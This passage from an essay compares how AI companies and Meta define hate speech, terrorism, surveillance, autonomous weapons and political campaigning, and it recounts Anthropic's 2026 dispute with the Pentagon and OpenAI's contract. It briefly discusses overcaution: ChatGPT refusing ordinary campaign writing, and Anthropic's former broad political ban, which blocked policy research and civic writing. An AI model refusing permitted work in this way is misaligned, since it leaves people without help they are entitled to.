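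Meta considers both the speaker's intention and the likely effect of the speech. It allows people to quote slurs to condemn them, or to use them about themselves, "where the speaker's intention is clear". It generally permits attacks on concepts and institutions, unless an attack is likely to soon lead to violence, intimidation or discrimination against people connected with its target.

The distinction between people and ideas matters most for religion. A woman who has left Islam should be able to say that its teachings are false and cruel, and a rule that protected beliefs as well as believers could silence her. But someone who hates Muslims can write "Islam" when he means "Muslims". The argument over the IHRA definition of antisemitism involves a similar substitution. Meta's exception for imminent harm covers the most dangerous cases, but it requires a reviewer to predict what readers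 will do.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and narrowed it, with immediate effect worldwide. The previous text, last revised in February 2024, barred calling a protected group uneducated, writing "I don't like" followed by the group's name, comparing women to household objects, calling transgender people "it", and denying that a protected group exists. The current policy lists none of these, though it still bans many serious insults, including calling a group ugly, worthless or dirty.

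Meta also added exceptions that let users argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and for keeping gay people out of those jobs if the argument rests on religious belief. The exceptions also permit allegations of "mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", but Meta still forbids the same allegations about a race or a religion.

These choices are public and contested. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Meta's services what they can say on television or in Congress. In the policy, Meta justifies the exception for mental illness by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". On the day Meta announced the changes, GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, called them "a wholesale abandonment of the norms and best practices of content moderation".

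Meta's reason does not explain why the exception covers only gender and sexual orientation. People argue just as fiercely about Islam and immigration, yet Meta does not let them call Muslims mentally ill. Meta could answer that mental illness is more central to disputes over gender identity, where doctors and legislators discuss diagnoses. But that answer doesn't work for sexual orientation, since American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973. Read literally, the exception also lets users call women mentally ill, because the allegation would be "based on gender". That looks more like a drafting error than a commitment, and Meta could show that it was an error by correcting the wording.

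The word "transgenderism" implies a judgement because it makes a trait sound like a doctrine. An attack on transgender people is then easier to present as an attack on an idea, which Meta generally allows. Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* records that the company's Oversight Board asked it to remove the word so that the policy would be "framed neutrally". Meta replied that it would consider ways to update its terminology, but the word was still in the policy in late October 2026.

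### Four boundary cases

Small differences in wording matter most in cases like these:

- **Religion:** A user writes that Catholicism is a cruel superstition.
- **Slur:** A Black man greets a friend with a racial slur that Black people have reclaimed.
- **Men:** A user writes that men are selfish.
- **Gender identity:** A user writes that there is no such thing as a trans woman.

The verdicts below are readings of the published words. A classifier trained on the same words may behave differently.

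| Definition | Religion | Slur | Men | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably allowed: not discrimination against people | Probably allowed | Unclear: an insult may not be a "discriminatory practice" | Unclear: "hateful behavior" has no definition |
| OpenAI | Unclear: could be hate "based on" religion | Probably allowed: expresses no hate | Probably barred | Unclear: lists gender but not gender identity |
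| Google (ShieldGemma) | Unclear: a religion may itself be a protected attribute | Unclear: the guideline names racial slurs | Probably barred as belittling | Unclear: may be belittling |
| MLCommons | Allowed: covers only people | Allowed: demeans nobody | Unclear: may be too mild to demean | Unclear: may be demeaning |
| Meta | Allowed unless likely to contribute to imminent harm | Allowed if the intention is clear | Probably barred as an insult to character | Probably allowed; barred before 2025 |

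None of the five policies clearly bars the remark about Catholicism, but two are ambiguous. Google's guideline covers content that targets "protected attributes", which a reviewer could take to include a religion as well as its members. If Google means only people, it could clarify this by adding a word or two.

Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading of the MLCommons category would not prohibit the reclaimed slur, although their audit found that no system they tested reliably agreed with members of the communities concerned. Even within Meta, the rules differ for ads and ordinary posts. Its advertising standards, also called *Hateful Conduct*, forbid slurs in any context, including contexts where Meta allows them in ordinary posts. A Black comedian could therefore post a joke that uses a reclaimed slur but not pay to promote it.

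As the remark about men shows, a short definition can leave out a lot. OpenAI's doesn't specify how bad an insult has to be to count as hate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a better idea of the threshold by describing some of the training data. To reduce bias, OpenAI made artificial examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was labelled hateful if the subject was a demographic group, such as Latinos, and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier model's average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Labelling the examples this way also involved a moral judgement that a fairly mild generalization about a group is hate, which developers could not learn from the definition alone.

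Meta's rules against its most severe attacks do not cover groups "representing less than half of a group", so a single word can change whether a remark breaks them. They would prohibit "men are rapists" but not "some men are rapists", which is true.

People who agree on almost everything else about hate disagree about the sentence on trans women. Some read it as denying that a group of people exists, and others as a claim about what the word "woman" means. Meta's older text fits the first reading, since it listed "no such thing as" a protected group among its most serious attacks. Its current text is closer to the second. Under the remaining definitions, whoever applies the words "hate", "belittling" or "demeans" has to decide.

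### Measuring the disagreement

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes measured how much moderation systems differ in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025). They generated more than 1.3 million sentences, each combining "all" or "some" with the name of a group, a hateful phrase and, in some cases, a call to action. The sentences covered 125 groups, some under both neutral names and slurs. The researchers ran the sentences through seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation classifiers, Google's Perspective API, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

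The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences. Their scores were closer for groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than for those defined by education, economic class or personal interests. Closed lists of protected traits leave out most of the latter groups, so the result is consistent with the choice of traits affecting the scores. But the systems also differ in their training data and in how they calculate scores, so the result does not prove that the definitions caused the gap. The test sentences were also more formulaic than those people usually write.

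Other studies have varied the definition directly. Korre and colleagues gave three open language models different definitions of hate speech and found that the models' answers changed with the complexity of the definition. Definitions seem to influence people less. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Björn Ross and colleagues asked two groups to judge German tweets about refugees, and showed only one group Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Those who saw it shifted their opinions partly towards it, but did not agree with one another more reliably. Agreement scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

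## Terrorism, surveillance and weapons: definitions borrowed from the state

Anthropic bans terrorism in the same list as hateful behaviour and defines neither. For terrorism, though, a reviewer can consult the definitions in statutes and government lists of terrorist organisations. Governments also have detailed rules on surveillance and weapons. A company that borrows these texts has much less to draft, but it also adopts the choices officials made in them, some for purposes that have little to do with chatbots.

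### Can a state commit terrorism?

The US State Department writes its yearly reports on terrorism under a statute that limits the word to politically motivated violence against noncombatants by "subnational groups or clandestine agents". A militia that bombs a market to frighten voters fits this definition, but an air force that openly bombs the same market for the same reason does not, although its commanders may be guilty of a war crime. The philosopher Igor Primoratz defines terrorism as deliberate violence against innocent people that is meant to intimidate others, regardless of who carries it out, and he thinks states have committed a great deal of it.

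A reasonable defence of the narrower definition is that the laws of war already cover armies. Critics reply that the word "terrorist" carries more condemnation than most legal terms, so governments gain by reserving it for their enemies. Members of the United Nations have been negotiating a general treaty against terrorism since the 1990s, but they still disagree about whether it should cover state forces and people who fight a foreign occupation.

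Suppose a student asks Claude for a speech defending the 1945 bombing of Dresden on the ground that it broke German morale. The speech comes close to promoting terrorism under Primoratz's definition, but not under the State Department's. The student might break a rule either way, because Anthropic separately forbids promoting "any act of violence" against groups.

Reviewers can avoid this argument by checking a government's list of terrorist groups. Customers can look up the same list, the officials who compile it have intelligence that no company has, and an American company that helps a listed group risks prosecution even if its own policy allows the help. But governments also use their lists for foreign policy. The United States listed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group, in 2018 and removed it in July 2025, about six months after the group's leader became Syria's president.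 Until 2008 Nelson Mandela needed a waiver to enter the United States, because American officials had classed the African National Congress as a terrorist organisation.

Governments also disagree with one another. The United States lists the whole of Hezbollah, while the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013. If a campaign worker in Beirut asks an AI model for help with a leaflet for one of Hezbollah's parliamentary candidates, whether the model should help depends on whose list the company uses. The main American list covers only foreign organisations, so an American militia cannot appear on it, however violent it is. In February 2025 the State Department added to that list eight Latin American cartels and gangs, which kill mostly for money.

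### From "depict support" to "material support"

In June 2024 Anthropic forbade users to "depict support" for organisations or individuals associated with terrorism, violent extremism or hateful behaviour. Read literally, this covered a novelist's scene in which a crowd cheers a bomber. The current policy instead forbids users to "provide material support" for such organisations or individuals. This clause no longer covers the novelist's scene, though another still bans promoting terrorism.

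"Material support" is a term from American criminal law, where it covers training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Americans who wanted to teach two listed organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to petition the United Nations and settle disputes peacefully. Six justices held that Congress could make this a crime. They reasoned that such help frees an organisation's resources for violence and makes it look more legitimate. The three dissenters thought the government had not justified punishing people for teaching peaceful political methods.

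An aid worker who asks Claude to prepare the same lesson would therefore be providing material support in the legal sense, but probably not in the everyday sense, since "material" suggests cash or equipment. Anthropic has not specified which sense it intends. Its clause is also wider than the statute in one respect, because it covers anyone "associated with" extremism or hateful behaviour and not only listed groups, so a reviewer can only partly rely on the statute to interpret it.

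### Two limits on military use

A reviewer can adopt a government's definition without the government noticing. In 2026, a government demanded that a company adopt its definitions, and the company refused.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's public policy would rule out much of their work, because it bans developing weapons, tracking people without their consent and "battlefield management". But since at least June 2024, the policy has also let Anthropic tailor the restrictions in contracts with some government customers to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the military's version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive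 cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

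Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". Amodei thought these weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He gave an example of mass domestic surveillance but did not define it. In his example, the government buys records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI assembles them into a picture of each person's life. He conceded that this might be legal, and argued that the law had "not yet caught up" with AI.

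Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical and could disappear as models improve. He objected to surveillance on moral grounds, but only to surveillance of Americans. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so this restriction doesn't protect a student in Karachi. One defence of treating Americans differently is that a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns to stay in power. But Amodei also appealed to "fundamental liberties", and people outside the United States may reasonably ask why the restriction doesn't protect theirs.

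On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had received before.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected, and its published contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes".

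OpenAI could accept this because it believed the law already prohibited the uses it wanted to exclude. It said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. The contract also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with a list of surveillance laws and orders. Critics quickly pointed out that this might not cover information that anyone could buy. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the original wording did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers.

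On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment that bars anyone from "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also agreed that this ruled out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data.

### Four words about watching people

Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys a year of location records for a million American phones and asks a model which owners attended an anti-war protest. Most people would call this surveillance. Whether the contract forbids it depends on how officials interpret a few ordinary words.

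The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which OpenAI's contract cites, defines "electronic surveillance" mainly as using a device to acquire communications or to monitor people where they would expect privacy. Buying a company's records doesn't obviously fit that definition. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that "surveillance" does not include the activities that worry people most. He doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to building dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so his view of a rival's contract should be treated with some caution.

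"Collection" has an even odder history. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper, who was under oath, answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." A few months later, documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the agency was gathering Americans' phone records in bulk. Clapper compared the data to books in a library and said that to him collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and opening it. He later apologised and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

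*All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, says that in standard government usage, officials "gather" data when they fill a database and "collect" it when they search. That was once close to the Pentagon's written rule. Its 1982 regulations counted electronic data as collected only after someone had processed it into intelligible form. A 2016 manual instead counts data as collected when an intelligence unit receives it, so the post probably overstates how much official and ordinary usage still differ.

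"Intentionally" matters because of what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. An agency that taps an undersea cable to find foreign terrorists knows it will also pick up Americans' messages. It does not count those Americans as targets, but under certain rules it may keep their messages and search them later. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Some of this collection has a legitimate technical reason, since an agency can't always tell whose data is passing through a cable before copying it. In everyday speech, though, "incidental" suggests a small accident, and people usually hold you responsible for a side effect you foresaw and accepted.

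The remaining word, "unconstrained", applies to very little if taken literally, because a search that requires a supervisor's signature is constrained even if it covers the whole country.

| Word | Broad reading of the analyst's search | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Forbidden: she is following people's movements | Allowed: nobody intercepted a communication |
| Collection | Began when she bought the records | Began when she searched them |
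| Intentionally | Forbidden: she knows the phones belong to Americans | Allowed if her target is a foreign agent in the crowd |
| Unconstrained | Forbidden: she has no reason to suspect most of the owners | Allowed if any rule limits the search |

The amendment made a difference here, because searching bought data for American protesters is "deliberate tracking", and a Pentagon lawyer would struggle to argue otherwise. But the analyst could run the same search to find one foreign agent and learn the names of thousands of Americans in the process. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* lists what the ban on "deliberate" surveillance means for that kind of search among its open questions.

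OpenAI may also have misjudged what the law allowed when it agreed to defer to the law, and so permitted more than it realised. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept reported, however, that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without warrants and with its lawyers' approval.

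### Human judgement over the use of force

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this requirement without a person deciding each time whether to fire. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it regulates such weapons without banning them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, explains that people need only take part in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

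The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Astral Codex Ten quotes the government's position that it is "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility makes sense because a gun that defends a ship from incoming missiles has to fire faster than a sailor can react, while a drone that hunts for one man in a city does not. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, and it also wants to use the weapons.

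OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon's directive requires human judgement rather than human control, the ban might never apply. OpenAI could answer that the contract's next sentence cites the directive, so a court would probably read "human control" as a reference to it. Even under that reading, the clause would prohibit only what the Pentagon's own policy already prohibited.

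Anthropic's definition also leaves unclear whether a ship's defensive gun is restricted. The company's chief executive wrote of weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", but a sailor switches the gun on and can switch it off. If that keeps her in the loop, the restriction may also allow a swarm of drones that an officer launches with one command and could recall. If it doesn't, the restriction covers a weapon that navies have used for decades. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him to call them in real time if he needed an exception. Calling a supplier during a missile attack is unworkable, and a definition with worked examples would have served both sides better.

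### Replies from OpenAI and the Pentagon

OpenAI mainly replies that its safeguards do not depend on the contract's wording. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud. OpenAI operates the safety systems around them, including classifiers it can update, and has employees with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon's staff. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. Anthropic had weaker protection. The court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

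The argument about the cloud is less convincing, because a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. The classifiers could matter much more. But if OpenAI used them to block a lawful search of bought data, the Pentagon could no longer use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The published parts of the agreement do not make clear which side would prevail.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. This is plausible for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by date, but less so for the opening permission, which mentions only "applicable law". The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that this wording would freeze the law in place.

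The Pentagon's reply concerns authority. Hegseth wrote that the American people and their commander-in-chief, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the military's future. In a post reproduced in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise insisted that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) makes a more practical case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

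These are serious arguments. Voters can remove a president, and few people would want a handful of executives to set defence policy through their terms of service. Anthropic did not dispute the general principle. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his company's exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

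The argument from democracy works best for rules that elected legislators have debated. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can revise it without a vote in Congress. Congress also never decided that the government should be free to analyse every American's movements with AI, because this wasn't possible when it wrote most of the relevant laws. An "all lawful uses" standard doesn't distinguish between questions Congress has settled and those it hasn't considered.

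Even where Congress has permitted something, a company isn't obliged to help with it, just as a printer may refuse to print a lawful leaflet. In March the judge in California wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another vendor, according to a copy posted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The comparison with a printer would be weaker if only one or two companies could supply the technology, because their refusal would then work almost like a law. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

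### The lawsuits over "supply chain risk"

The penalty also depended on a definition. In one of the two laws that Hegseth used, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could subvert a national security system, for example by sabotaging it or maliciously adding unwanted functions. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Under this reasoning, a supplier that openly negotiates a restriction can count as a potential saboteur.

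Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models and relied mainly on a loss of trust.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he had said at the hearing in May that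 the model "might not work in ways the government wants". That is true of every current AI model, so it cannot alone explain why the label fits only one company. Judge Karen Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the definition.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by early December, so the designation still stands under the law that the appeals court considered.

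### Is deferring to the law neutral?

A company might conclude that it should stay out of such disputes. People disagree about surveillance and war, and the company has no special authority on either, whereas the law comes from a procedure that most citizens accept even when they lose. On this argument, a company that adopts the law's definitions and adds nothing takes no side of its own.

This is a good argument for deference, but it doesn't make deference neutral. Civil liberties groups and the Pentagon disagree about searching bought data, and "all lawful uses" adopts the Pentagon's position. OpenAI's amendment also takes a side, because it moved the line towards the civil liberties groups' position.

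A company that defers to the law must also decide whether "law" includes a department's own policies, whether to follow the law as it was on the day of signing or as it may later become, and whether to accept legal opinions that it is not allowed to read. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the office that produced the torture memo also claimed that President George W. Bush had inherent constitutional power to order the mass collection of phone records without warrants. Each of the company's choices can change which searches a model will run.

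Companies also rarely defer to the law consistently. Anthropic defers to "applicable privacy laws" on privacy rights, but not to local law on the age of a minor. Its public ban on tracking people covers "analysis of previously collected data", which makes it much stricter than American law on bought records. Each decision may have a good reason, but together they show that the company follows the law where it finds the law acceptable, and a company with different values would follow it on different questions.

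The clearest test of this deference is whether the companies would extend it to another country. If a government that had made it legal to track dissidents asked for the same contract, covering all lawful uses, a company that was neutral about the content of the law would have to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly refuse, and both explain their work for the Pentagon partly by their support for democracy. Their deference depends on a judgement that American institutions are good enough to trust with these questions. Many people share that judgement, but others contest it, particularly those who think the executive has escaped the control of Congress and the courts.

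A company that defers for this reason can say so. It can also name the laws it means, the date of the version it accepts and the person who settles disputes about what they permit. OpenAI has published the names of the laws and one date. As for who settles disputes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites.

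## Political content: campaigning, misinformation and neutrality

OpenAI deferred to the law on military surveillance, but it wrote its own definition of political campaigning. American election law deals mainly with who pays for a message and whether they disclose it. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help-centre article that explains its usage policies, defines campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure.

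### A speech and 200 text messages

Suppose a mother wants to defeat a proposed school tax in her town. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT may write her a speech for the town meeting, because a person will deliver it. It may also suggest slogans, summarise polls and prepare notes for her volunteers. But it may not write one text message for retired people and another for parents, even if she reads every message before sending it. It also may not work out which neighbours should get which message, or run a chatbot that discusses the tax with voters. These limits apply to all users, not only official campaigns.

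OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages count as "scaled". Its examples of forbidden uses include campaign emails, posts and comments, so one reviewer might block a single Facebook post about the tax, while another might allow it because one post isn't scaled. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale, or that automates distribution. A campaign manager could probably answer that question, but the mother may not know what it means.

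The exception for speeches shows that OpenAI isn't concerned with the size of the audience. A presidential candidate could read out ChatGPT's words to 20 million television viewers, while the mother couldn't send segmented texts to 200 neighbours. A good reason to treat the two differently is that everyone hears the same speech and opponents can answer it, whereas a campaign that segments its messages can promise retired people one thing and parents another without either group finding out. But that doesn't explain why the ban also covers a campaign email sent unchanged to every voter.

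The definition covers only advocacy about candidates, parties and ballot measures. An oil company using ChatGPT to write thousands of posts praising natural gas would not be campaigning unless the posts also took a side in an election. OpenAI bans lobbying separately, but the article doesn't define it. The word "implied" in the definition makes the oil company's case harder to judge, because a post about gas could help the one candidate who supports drilling. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court limited part of campaign finance law to explicit phrases such as "vote for", because discussion of issues is so hard to separate from support for candidates. OpenAI's broader wording leaves that distinction to a reviewer.

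These rules disadvantage a school board candidate who works alone much more than a campaign that can pay writers. Campaigns that ignore the rules also gain an advantage over those that obey them. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis which found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, two of whom stated in their filings that they had used it for advertising. ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers for the Post's reporters in the summer but refused the same request in September. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, complained that a campaign could use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it.

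In a help-centre article, OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". On that reasoning, segmented messages are risky for now but not necessarily wrong, and the ban could end once people have adapted. The company's late-2025 usage policy suggested a harsher view. It listed campaigning and lobbying beside fraud, scams and election interference, in a paragraph about people who manipulate or deceive others or interfere with their rights. A volunteer who sends honest emails does not manipulate or deceive anyone or interfere with their rights. The reason in the help-centre article fits her case better, but she would have to look outside the policy to find it.

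### From advocacy to deception

Anthropic once had a broader ban than OpenAI's. In June 2024 it forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) presented this as a clearer version of a ban the company had always had. Read literally, the ban covered the mother's speech and a student's essay against the death penalty. A separate clause on lobbying would have covered a letter asking a senator to protect a river.

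In August 2025 Anthropic said it had thought the ban appropriate while the risks were unknown, but that users had found that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. It replaced the ban with rules against deception, election disruption and voter targeting. Rijo reports that the current policy no longer includes the 2025 ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic now forbids automated messages to voters at scale only if they "conceal their artificial origin". The mother could therefore ask Claude for both text messages, provided they were honest and any automated ones disclosed that a machine had produced them.

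Journalists disagreed about the direction of the latest change. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, described the company as tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo emphasised the restriction it had removed. Both descriptions are partly true, since Anthropic also gathered its rules on fake accounts and fake news sites into a new section. But the new policy took effect nine days after Election Day, so the old ban on targeting still applied throughout the campaign.

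Anthropic's rule against tracking people without their consent may still prohibit part of what that ban covered. It might apply to a campaign that chose its audience by browsing history, but probably not to one that sorted voters by age.

Anthropic and OpenAI now disagree about what is wrong with political persuasion by AI. Anthropic objects to deception and intimidation, while OpenAI also restricts honest persuasion when AI produces it at scale. People who think finely targeted messages damage elections even when they are true will prefer OpenAI's rule.

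This difference affects the companies' statistics too. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. A model that followed OpenAI's rules might have scored lower for refusing some of the legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. The figure would almost certainly have been higher under the 2024 wording, which covered advocacy for any position.

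### "Misleading" and "conspiratorial"

Rules against deception require someone to decide what is deceptive. In 2024 Anthropic headed the relevant section "Do Not Spread Misinformation". The heading now refers to "Disinformation", which usually means falsehoods spread on purpose, but not all the rules under it require intent. The section still covers "false or misleading information" about medicine, health and science, and another section applies the same phrase to candidates, parties and policies. Like the broad bans that Klyman found in 2024, these rules can apply to honest mistakes.

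A misleading statement can also be true. Suppose the mother warns in her leaflet that the new tax will cost an average family $400 a year, but leaves out that a $350 tax will expire the same day. The new tax's supporters would call this misleading. She could answer that the family will indeed pay $400, that the expiry of the old tax was supposed to be a saving, and that no leaflet has room for everything. A reviewer would have to decide what voters would infer from the leaflet and which missing facts they ought to have. Which facts he thinks they ought to have depends partly on what he thinks the vote is about.

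The word "conspiratorial" is even harder to apply. Anthropic forbids "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity", and unlike its other clauses on information, this one doesn't require the narrative to be false or misleading. American tobacco companies worked together for decades to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A historian who asks Claude to help her tell that story is writing about a conspiracy and naming those responsible, but Anthropic surely doesn't mean to stop her. People mostly call a story conspiratorial when they think it is unfounded, so a reviewer has to judge whether the historian's evidence is good enough before deciding whether the word applies.

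Neither clause specifies who decides what is true. This hardly matters for the date of an election or the address of a polling station, because officials publish the answer, and Claude directs American users who ask to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. It matters more for claims that experts are still investigating. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made, treating an open question as settled. It stopped that May, when the claim was still unproven but scientists and the US government were beginning to take the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously.

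The best argument for broad wording is that a false cure can kill someone even if the person recommending it believes it works. That argument is strong for medicine but weaker for "policies", where two economists can each consider the other's account of a tax misleading.

Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns mostly avoids judging whether content is true, because it deals with who is speaking. Anthropic wrote it after finding that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. An investigator can establish that one firm runs 50 supposedly independent websites without deciding whether anything on them is true.

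But rules about origin also involve a value judgement. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions from retaliation. Anthropic forbids users to "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content meant to influence public opinion, which would seem to cover her leaflets. The clause is presumably meant for companies that pay for fake grassroots movements. Anthropic could exempt individuals who speak for themselves and pay their own printing costs.

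### Scoring a model for political bias

Besides restricting users, a company has to decide how its model should answer questions about politics. The introduction to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentions the tension between taking a neutral political stance and helping a user to explore ideas freely, and resolves it with defaults that users can override. By default, the objectivity rule tells the model to describe significant views fairly, giving more weight to those with better evidence, and to keep out of moral disputes, but a user can ask for a one-sided essay. The rule makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should say are wrong.

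OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures numerically how well models follow this rule. Its researchers wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. One question was neutral, two leaned slightly left or right, and two were emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question asked why "we" were funding "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one was a complaint about an invasion. The researchers also wrote example answers to show what objectivity should look like.

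A second AI model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several "legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

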